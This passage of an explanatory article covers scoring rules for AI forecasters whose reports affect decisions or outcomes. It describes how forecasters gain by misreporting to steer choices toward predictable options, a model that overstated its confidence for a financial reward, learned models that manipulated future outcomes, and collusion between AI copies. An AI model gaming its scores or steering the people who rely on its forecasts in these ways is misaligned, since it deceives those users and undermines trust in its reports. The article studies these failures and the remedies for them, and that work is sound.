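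The model also exaggerated on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being correct. Its average confidence was 0.096 above its accuracy when the researchers asked for it directly, and the gap doubled to 0.192 in the game. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% were correct 87% of the time when the researchers asked directly, but only 74% of the time in the game.

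By the paper's calculation, bluffing in the two-round game would deprive a trusting user of 68% of the benefit of an honest agent. Most of that loss (71%) would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because the user could no longer rely on a confident report to tell easy tasks from hard ones. These figures come from a simulated user and a model given a financial motive, so they don't show how often models exaggerate in ordinary use.

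How clearly the prompt states the incentive also matters. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and distorted reports of what had influenced their answers. When the prompt listed each report's expected payoff, they nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff, whether or not it was truthful. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rules, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under rules that favoured it.

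The same study shows that a proper score can fail to keep a forecaster honest if the report affects whether it is audited. In 600 simulated cases scored with the Brier score, hiding the influences was the best policy in 39.7% of cases when the chance of an audit depended on the report. Honesty was best in every case when the chance was independent of the report, and in 98.4% of cases when every report had at least a 10% chance of an audit.

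## How can forecasts about several options be honest when only one is tried?

To get honest forecasts, the decision maker has to choose partly at random, or reward something other than a single forecaster's accuracy on the option tried. Suppose a company can launch one of two product designs and asks an AI system for each design's chance of success. These are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the company takes a particular action. The company can score only the forecast for the design it launches, because it never learns how the other would have done. Since the company uses the forecasts to choose a design, they also determine which forecast is scored. This gives the AI system a reason to lie even if, unlike the seller of crop covers, it gains nothing from the decision itself.

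### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose design A would succeed with probability 0.6 and design B with probability 0.1. The forecaster knows this, and the company launches the design with the higher forecast.

| | Honest reports | Dishonest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Forecast for B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Design launched | A | B |
| Forecaster's expected Brier score | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
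| Company's chance of success | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The lie improves the forecaster's expected score by 0.15 but takes away most of the company's chance of success. Over many such decisions, the forecaster would still look perfectly calibrated, because the designs launched after forecasts of 0.1 would succeed 10% of the time.

An honest forecast of q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is best when q is close to 0 or 1. The forecaster therefore wants the company to pick the more predictable design. If A is the better design, the forecaster's gain from a switch to B is

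q_A(1 − q_A) − q_B(1 − q_B) = (q_A − q_B)(1 − q_A − q_B).

The forecaster gains by lying exactly when the two probabilities add up to less than 1, so lying is a danger when the options are unlikely to succeed. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the forecaster has no reason to lie.

Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have a similar problem. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker uses the final prices to choose one, and the organiser cancels all trades on the others. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3.

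If this trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because nobody tries solar. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects a reward for improving the solar forecast. The trader is drawn to the option on which the market is most wrong, whether or not that option is predictable.

### The impossibility result

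Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score can make complete honesty a forecaster's only best policy if the decision maker always takes the apparent best option. A weaker goal, called quasi-strict properness, is that the decision maker takes the truly best option and gets an honest forecast for it, while the forecaster has no incentive to lie about the others. Othman and Sandholm also proved that symmetric scores such as the Brier and log scores, which treat success and failure alike, cannot achieve this.

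The problem arises because the score is symmetric, so an honest forecast of 0.1 has the same expected score as an honest forecast of 0.9. A symmetric score that is also strictly proper is worst, on average, for an option with an even chance of success. The forecaster would therefore rather see the company launch a design with a 10% chance of success than one with a 50% chance.

Chen and colleagues extended the first result to decision markets. They prove that honest reporting can be the single best strategy for every trader only if each option has a positive probability of being tried, whatever the final forecasts are. If some set of final forecasts would leave option A with no chance of being tried, two traders who disagree only about A expect the same score from any given report. The same report is then best for both of them, although it cannot match both of their beliefs.

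With a single forecaster, the decision maker may exclude an option after certain forecasts, provided that arbitrarily close to each of these there is another forecast after which every option could still be chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that this technical exception has any practical use.

### Choosing at random

The repair is to give every option some chance and divide each score by the probability of the option taken. Suppose the company launches the design with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. A score for the less favoured design then counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, and a score for the favoured one counts 1/0.95 = 1.05 times. The probabilities cancel:

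expected penalty = 0.95 × (Brier score for favoured design)/0.95 + 0.05 × (Brier score for other design)/0.05
= sum of the two expected Brier scores.

The forecaster now faces the same expected penalty as if the company launched both designs. Honest reports have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0.05 for A raises this by (0.05 − 0.6)² = 0.3025, to about 0.63. The forecaster gains nothing by changing which design the company favours.

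Randomness without the weights would not be enough to favor honest forecasts. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.95 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.23, which is worse than the dishonest forecaster's 0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.54 = 0.11.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. According to Chen and colleagues, the company can read the forecasts first and then choose any probabilities it likes, as long as none is zero and the weights match them. The forecaster only has to trust the company to meet those two conditions.

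Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to build the weights into ordinary trading. A contract on B's success pays $20 if the company launches B and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. With a 5% chance of launch and a 10% chance of success if launched, the contract's expected value is 0.05 × 0.1 × $20 = $0.10, so its price can still serve as a forecast of B's chance of success. But a buyer loses the whole purchase price 99.5% of the time.

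A smaller chance of launching B costs the company less but makes the forecaster's penalty vary more. The table shows this for an honest forecaster.

| Chance of launching B | Weight on B's score | Company's chance of success | Largest possible penalty | Standard deviation of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 35% | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 20 | 57.5% | 16.2 | 1.13 |
| 1% | 100 | 59.5% | 81 | 2.56 |
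| 0.1% | 1,000 | 59.95% | 810 | 8.10 |

The average penalty is 0.33 in every row. The largest penalty occurs when the company launches B and B unexpectedly succeeds. A human expert would need large reserves to accept such terms. At 0.1%, an AI system in training has a related difficulty, because it would see a result for B only once in 1,000 decisions on average.

Whether the occasional bad choice is acceptable depends on the stakes. A website that tests two page layouts loses little by sometimes showing the worse one. A hospital cannot give one patient in twenty the treatment it expects to be worse just to keep a forecaster honest. Forecasters may also doubt that a decision maker will go through with a choice everyone expects to fail, and that doubt removes their incentive to forecast honestly.

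### What learning systems did

In simulations, some learning systems learned to report the profitable false forecast, but many did not. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) trained simple programs to forecast which of two urns was the "good" type in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. In good urns, two-thirds of the balls were red, compared with one-third in bad urns. Each program drew a ball from one of the urns, updated the previous program's forecasts and received a log score for the improvement.

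When the decision maker picked the favoured urn 90% of the time and used the weights, the programs learned to report accurately. Together they did about as well as one program that saw every ball. The remaining gap from an ideal decision maker came from the 10% of choices that went to the less favoured urn.

When the decision maker always picked the favoured urn, a program working alone still learned to report accurately in most runs. In other runs, after drawing a red ball, it reported accurately on the urn the ball came from but understated the other one. This made the decision maker pick the urn the program had learned something about, which raised the program's score. A similar false report after a blue ball would also have raised the score, but only if it was large enough to reverse the choice, and the training method did not find it because it improves behaviour in small steps.

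When three programs forecast in sequence, the first exaggerated both urns' chances and the later ones corrected the exaggeration. The final forecasts were quite accurate, but the first program received most of the reward. An improper score can therefore produce good decisions for a while, but its incentives don't ensure that they stay good.

### Forecasting a proxy

A company that wants to launch the better design every time can score forecasts of a proxy, something related to success that it can observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) uses a private signal held by the decision maker as the proxy. This could be the result of a small customer trial of each design, which the company keeps secret until the forecasts are in.

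Suppose the trial gives a good result with probability 2/3 for a design that would succeed and 1/3 for one that would fail. If a design's chance of success is q, the chance of a good trial result is

(2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = (1 + q)/3.

An honest forecaster reports 0.53 for A's trial and 0.37 for B's. The company converts these back to 0.6 and 0.1, combines them with the trial results and launches the better design. The launch doesn't affect the forecaster's score, so the forecaster gains nothing by trying to influence it.

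The weakness is that a noisy proxy reduces the penalty for lying. A forecaster who wants the company to believe that A's chance is 0.05 has to report 0.35 for the trial instead of 0.53. This adds 0.034 to the expected Brier score, a ninth of what the same lie adds when the company scores forecasts of success directly, so a modest outside reward could outweigh the penalty.

The method also assumes that the company knows, or can learn, how the trial relates to success. The trial's errors must be independent of the forecasters' own information. If a forecaster's evidence comes from the same unrepresentative customers as the trial, the forecaster may predict the trial well but the launch badly.

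Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that a decision maker without a signal pay one adviser a share of the result in return for the adviser's signal, which the other forecasters then predict. Another option is to reward two people for reports that agree, with a correction for agreement that carries no information. Both versions fail if the people who supply the signal collude with those who forecast it. After about five million training steps in a simulation of the basic method, the decisions became as good as those of an ideal reasoner who saw every signal.

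### Paying for results

The company could instead ask only which design to launch and pay $100 if that design succeeds. The forecaster expects $60 from recommending A and $10 from recommending B, so its interests match the company's, and the company can always follow the advice. The impossibility result does not apply here because the payment is asymmetric, favouring success over failure.

To learn the chance of success as well, the company can sell the forecaster up to 100 shares that each pay $1 if the launch succeeds. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. A forecaster who recommends A buys 60 shares, since the 61st would cost more than its expected value of 60 cents. The number of shares bought shows the forecaster's estimate of the chance of success. This forecaster's expected profit is $17.70, compared with $0.45 for one who recommends B and buys 10 shares.

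If x is the price at which the forecaster stops buying, in dollars, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the profit is, apart from rounding,

$50 × [y − (x − y)²].

The expression in brackets is the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train a model to state its confidence. The same formula works for answers and recommendations because giving an answer is a kind of recommendation.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every payment scheme that keeps both the expert's recommendation and forecast honest amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. They also prove that such a scheme can strictly reward honesty only about the result's expected value to the decision maker, not about its variance or the chance of a particular outcome.

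Any reward for accurately forecasting the outcome of the recommended action would tempt the expert to recommend something predictable. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, and a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes, so an honest forecaster would expect a score of 0.9 after recommending the best action and a perfect 0 after recommending the bad one.

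With several experts, the same theory generally rules out letting anyone bet against the project, since an expert who profits when the project fails has a reason to recommend one that will fail. The company also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind, because an expert must earn the same for evidence that overturns a plan as for evidence that confirms it, if both imply the same expected result. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's pay beforehand, according to how useful that expert's information is likely to be.

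Splitting the work between two experts can recover the full forecast. One recommends an action and is rewarded with a share of the result, while the other forecasts that action's outcomes and is rewarded with an ordinary proper score. This works if the second expert has no influence over the recommendation.

Paying the expert for results requires the decision maker to assign those results a numerical value. This is easy for profit but hard for a medical treatment or a public policy, and a badly chosen value gives the expert a reason to pursue the wrong goal. The decision maker only needs to value the outcome that occurs, but even that valuation can fail if the action changes what people want or how honestly they can report it.

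### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, scores two or more forecasters against each other, which avoids both random choices and rewards tied to results. He uses the reward that Kilgour and Gerchak proposed for contests. With two forecasters, X and Y, X's reward is Y's Brier score minus X's own, and Y's reward is the negative of that, so the two add up to zero. If the company launches a more predictable design, both Brier scores improve equally and neither forecaster gains.

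The company also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it takes the higher of the two forecasts for each design and launches the design with the highest resulting number. Suppose both forecasters falsely report 0.05 for A and truthfully report 0.1 for B. The company launches B, and both score zero. X could do better by truthfully reporting 0.6 for A, because the company would then launch A and X would beat Y by 0.3025 on average. If Y instead exaggerates B's chance to 0.9, the company launches B, and X, who honestly reported 0.1, beats Y by 0.64 on average.

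Hudson's theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. It covers equilibria, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best option, all the forecasters report the truth about it, and none has an incentive to lie about the other options. This makes the method quasi-strictly proper, which Othman and Sandholm had shown to be impossible for a symmetric score with one forecaster.

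Hudson also proves that any symmetric method that is quasi-strictly proper must use a zero-sum score of this kind. A developer who trains several forecasters on their separate accuracy should therefore not expect this protection.

Forecasts for untried options can still be wrong. In the example, both forecasters could report 0.5 for B without risk under the Brier score, because the company would launch A anyway. The log score rules out some of these errors. If Y reports 0 for B under the log score, X can report 0.61 to get B launched, and Y's expected loss is then infinite because B might succeed. Hudson shows that a decision maker who wants strict honesty about more options can randomise among those it is willing to try, without trying a disastrous one.

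Averaging the forecasts instead of believing the higher one also works with two forecasters if the decision maker maximises expected value, but it can fail with three. Suppose A's true chance is 0.6 and B's is 0.55, and all three forecasters report 0 for A and 0.55 for B. If one forecaster switches to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages become 0.33 for A and 0.37 for B, so the company still launches B. One forecaster therefore can't expose the lie alone, but two acting together could.

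Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user chose actions according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the models learn from their influence on the user's choice, which made manipulation easy for them to discover.

Models trained on ordinary accuracy learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. They became very accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy over all actions rose early and then fell, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, overall accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster and more thoroughly than training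 that only took away the incentive to manipulate.

These experiments support the mechanism, but the environment was tiny and the competing forecasts came from the same model, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on real decisions.

The score does little to discourage collusion. Two forecasters who agree to understate A both earn zero, as they would if both were honest. Each could gain by breaking the agreement, but a small shared reward from outside could be enough to keep them to it. Two copies of one AI system might not need to communicate to collude. If each expects the other to report whatever it reports itself, neither expects to gain by deviating.

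The guarantee can also fail when one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose X and Y both know that A's chance of success is 0.6. X also knows that B's chance is 0.35, but Y believes and reports 0.05. If X is honest, the company launches A and X earns nothing. If X reports 0.61 for B, the company launches B. X's forecast is then off by 0.26 and Y's by 0.30, giving squared errors of 0.068 and 0.09, so X gains 0.022 on average. Like the trader who misled the energy company, X profits by steering the decision to the option Y is most wrong about. The company's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.35.

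Hudson leaves a theory for forecasters with different information to future work, but notes that the slightly different forecasters in the experiments did not become dishonest. They differed only because training randomly switched off parts of the network, so neither had private information to exploit.

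## What happens when the forecast changes the outcome?

A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts, so a proper score can reward a forecast that stops being true once people read it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a forecast of high inflation, which may cause inflation by leading people to buy goods before their money loses value. The forecasts in the product example were not performative, because they affected which design the company launched but not how likely each design was to succeed.

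Some performative forecasts help cause outcomes that make them wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. Automated predictions of credit risk can lead customers to change the financial details the model relies on (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

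Let f(p) be the probability of the event after a forecaster publishes p. A fixed point is a forecast that is true once published:

p = f(p).

Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can safely base decisions on them. At least one fixed point exists whenever f has no sudden jumps.

### Three true forecasts of a bank run

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

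f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three are fixed points. Each would be a true forecast, so the newspaper can't choose among them by accuracy alone. But the bank is much safer if the newspaper publishes 0.1 than if it publishes 0.9.

| Report | Probability of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
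| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same expected Brier score, because both leave the same amount of uncertainty. A false forecast that a run is certain has a better expected score than any other report, including the three true ones, and it makes a run 94.6% likely. A system that maximised this score would therefore make a run very likely at a bank that a true forecast could have left fairly safe.

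### Why the best report is not the true one

A proper score can reward a false report even when only one true forecast exists. Suppose the event's probability is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p.

The only fixed point is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The expected Brier score for a report p is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²
= 0.3 − 0.4p + 0.6p².

The slope, −0.4 + 1.2p, is zero at p = 0.333. Reporting this forecast makes the true probability 0.367, so the forecast is too low by 0.033.

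To see where the advantage comes from, we can split the expected score into the squared error and the uncertainty that remains:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Moving the report from 0.375 to 0.333 adds 0.0011 to the squared error but reduces the uncertainty term by 0.0022. The Brier score is proper in the usual setting because the forecaster can't change the uncertainty term. A forecaster whose report affects the outcome can improve its score by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1.

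The pull grows with the forecast's influence on the event. In the table, the fixed point is always 0.375, and the only difference between cases is how far the event's probability moves for each unit of change in the forecast.

| Influence (slope of f) | Best Brier report | True probability after it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.373 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.150 |
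| 0.6 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

When the influence is 0.4, a reader with a cost ratio of 0.2 sees a forecast of 0.125 and does not protect. If the reader's own choice has no effect on the event, the expected loss is 0.275, compared with 0.2 for protecting.

### How large the error can be

For any smooth f, setting the slope of the expected Brier score to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2).

A true forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be the best report only if it is exactly 1/2 or its influence on the outcome is zero at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, strictly proper scores. If f is drawn at random from a suitably varied family of smooth functions, the probability that a best report between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero.

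They also bound the error. Let H(p) be an honest forecaster's expected penalty when the forecast has no influence, which is p(1 − p) for the Brier score. If f′ is never larger than L in either direction, then for a yes-or-no event

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |H′(p)/H″(p)|.

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is L|p − 1/2|, so the error is at most L/2. For the log score, the error is at most about 0.22L. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the score's error bound divided by 1 − L.

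In simulations, the actual errors can come close to these bounds. For yes-or-no events with a linear f, the largest error under the Brier score equals the bound for influences up to 0.5, where the error reaches 0.25. At higher influences the largest error shrinks, because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme forecast is nearly accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random linear worlds with five possible outcomes and found the best Brier report in 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the true distribution was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was at least 0.138. The error correlated at 0.31 with the strength of the forecast's influence and at 0.41 with how uneven the fixed point was. These worlds are artificial,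 and real forecasts may have much less influence.

### A repair for two outcomes

If the evaluator knows a limit on the forecast's influence, a different proper score can make the error as small as desired for a yes-or-no event. One such score, with higher values better, is

S(p, x) = e^(Kp) × (1/K + x − p),

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When the forecast affects the event, the slope of the expected score is

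e^(Kp) × [K(f(p) − p) + f′(p)].

This is zero when p − f(p) = f′(p)/K. With an influence f′(p) of 0.2 and K = 20, the error p − f(p) is 0.01. In the earlier example, the forecaster reports 0.3875 and the true probability is 0.3775.

The drawback is that the stakes vary hugely across probabilities. With K = 20, a small misreport lowers the expected score about nine million times as much near 0.9 as near 0.1. An AI system trained on this score would have little reason to learn about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, even among probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4.

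The score also favours high fixed points over low ones. If the newspaper used it to score forecasts of a bank run, it would reward the forecaster for causing one. The newspaper could reverse this by scoring forecasts of the bank's survival instead, but it would have to know which outcome it wanted.

With more than two outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, even when the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. When that influence is weak, the smallest error that any proper score can guarantee is at least proportional to the influence.

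### Fining forecasters who misreport

Chan adds an audit to the score. In one version, the chance of failing the audit is the squared distance between the report and r, the event's probability before anyone publishes a forecast. If publication then moves the probability a fraction α of the way from r to the report, and the fine for a failed audit is C, the best Brier report is

p = r + α(2r − 1)/(2C + 2 − 4α),

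as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the denominator is positive. The earlier example has r = 0.375 and α = 0.2. The best report is 0.333 with no fine, 0.359 with a fine of 1 and 0.373 with a fine of 10. Chan proves that no finite fine makes honesty optimal under any strictly proper score, unless r is 0, 1/2 or 1.

The solution is to drop the score and pay the forecaster a fixed amount, minus any fine. The forecaster then gains nothing by making the event predictable, and honesty minimises the expected fine. But an auditor who can tell how far a report is from r already knows much of what the forecaster was supposed to supply. Chan suggests that investigators could demand a financial institution's documents, but leaves open how anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

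Reporting r honestly also does not always give readers what they need. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the probability towards 1/2, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If r is 0.9, publishing 0.9 lowers the true probability to 0.644. The fixed point, where the published forecast equals the resulting probability, is about 0.78, but the audit would penalise a forecaster for reporting it.

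### Forecasting what follows from each response

When the response to a forecast changes the outcome, a forecaster can often avoid the problem by giving a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 1/2, and many cases are certain without distancing but impossible with it. Any forecast above 1/2 then makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no single forecast can be correct. The forecaster can still correctly give a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it.

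This works only if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. If the forecast also persuades people to stay home voluntarily, a forecast conditional only on official distancing is still performative. Boeken and colleagues prove that if any route is left out, there are worlds consistent with the assumed causes and effects in which no true forecast exists. In the bank example, the forecast acts through withdrawals, but the withdrawals are the run, so conditioning on them would leave nothing to forecast.

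Ordinary proper scores can still reward a forecaster for lying in conditional forecasts. Suppose a farmer knows that an old crop succeeds half the time. A new crop is worth 2.5 times as much if it succeeds, so the farmer will plant it if its forecast chance of success is above 0.2. The true chance is 0.1. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the farmer plants the old crop and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.21 for the new crop, the farmer plants it. The false forecast is then the one scored against the harvest, but the expected score still improves to 0.102, while the expected value of the harvest falls by half.

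Randomised decisions with weighted scores or Hudson's zero-sum scoring can remove incentives of this kind, under the conditions already described. Boeken and colleagues add a way to combine a share of the result with a reward for accuracy. Suppose the decision maker values results on a scale from 0 to 1, always takes the action that looks best from the forecasts, and knows that the expected results of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The forecaster can then receive

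value of the result + Δ × (proper score between 0 and 1, higher is better).

A forecaster who steers the decision to a worse but more predictable action loses more than Δ in reward for results and gains at most Δ in reward for accuracy. For this to hold when two actions might be almost equally good, the decision maker has to make the accuracy reward almost zero.

### Scoring against repeated outcomes

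Another method from Boeken and colleagues removes the unavoidable uncertainty from the Brier score, so that making the event more predictable earns nothing. It requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same published forecast. If the event happens in a share m of n outcomes, the penalty for a report p is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

On average, this penalty equals (p − f(p))², the squared error alone. It is lowest at a fixed point, which is 0.375 in the earlier example. With two outcomes per forecast, an honest report of 0.375 has a penalty of 0.39 if the event happens both times, 0.14 if it never happens and −0.23 if it happens once. Weighted by their probabilities, these penalties average exactly zero.

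A health service could use this method if it gave the same forecast to many similar patients, but a newspaper can't repeat a run on a particular bank. The method also assumes that a true forecast exists. If several exist, all have an expected penalty of zero, so the score gives a forecaster no reason to prefer either 0.9 or 0.1 for the bank.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

A developer can also change how the system learns. One method is to publish a forecast, observe how often the event follows, use that frequency as the next forecast, and repeat. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p and a first forecast of 0.5, the next forecasts are 0.4, 0.38 and 0.376, approaching the fixed point of 0.375. This method is sure to work if the influence is always below 1 by some fixed margin. With f(p) = 1 − p and a first forecast of 0.3, the forecasts would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

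Ordinary gradient training can have a similar effect in smaller steps. It compares the forecast with a recorded outcome and adjusts the forecast as if a different forecast would not have changed that outcome. For the Brier score, the average slope it follows is 2(p − f(p)), which is zero only at a fixed point. The true slope of the expected score has an extra term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), which creates the pull towards predictable outcomes. Training that optimises the score of the published forecast, including its effect on events, also follows this term.

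Retraining needs outcomes from after the forecast is published, and users have an inaccurate model until the forecasts stop changing. When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast, rather than a deliberate choice, determines which one retraining reaches. In the bank example, repeated retraining leads to 0.1 from any forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any forecast above it.

Prediction markets can produce a similar result without special training. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market, since no trader can then affect the outcome much.

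### What trained models did

In simulations, some training methods taught models to exploit their influence on what they predicted, while others did not. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had small models predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best immediate prediction for each was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round.

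Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used this trick. Many did when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many models at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Models that had made their own future easier to predict scored better, so the selection step copied them. Larger populations and more frequent selection made the behaviour more common.

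Moving the models between separate copies of the environment largely prevented this manipulation, because the benefit of making the future more predictable went to whichever model came next. This did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training improved accuracy faster there, but also changed the users more. When models of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way caused extra change only if they were more than 60% accurate. The models were tiny and the simulated users were designed to change, so the results show how selection can teach manipulation but not how often it happens in practice.

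There is no clear evidence that a deployed forecasting system has learned to steer events to improve its score. But training only on historical data may not prevent this. Hudson suggests that a model could learn a general goal of forecasting accurately, then learn after deployment that it can influence the outcomes.

### Separating the forecast from the choice to publish it

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design that deals with both selection and the choice among fixed points. Developers train a predictor on a fixed dataset, and neither the training objective nor the choice between versions of the model may depend on what happens after deployment. That rule would exclude the selection step in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Later outcomes may enter the data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary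 observations.

The predictor also learns to answer the question "how likely would the event be if the system published q?" A separate program then searches for a fixed point, a value of q that equals the answer. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria that people can inspect, including safety. For the bank, the predictor would supply f, and the program could publish 0.1 because a run would do harm. If no fixed point exists, the program can publish a forecast that is as close as possible to being true.

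The design requires the predictor to know how people will react to forecasts they have not yet seen. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. They also assume that past causes will operate the same way after deployment. They support the design with formal arguments that depend on these and other assumptions. No experiment has yet shown that a predictor trained this way would behave as intended.
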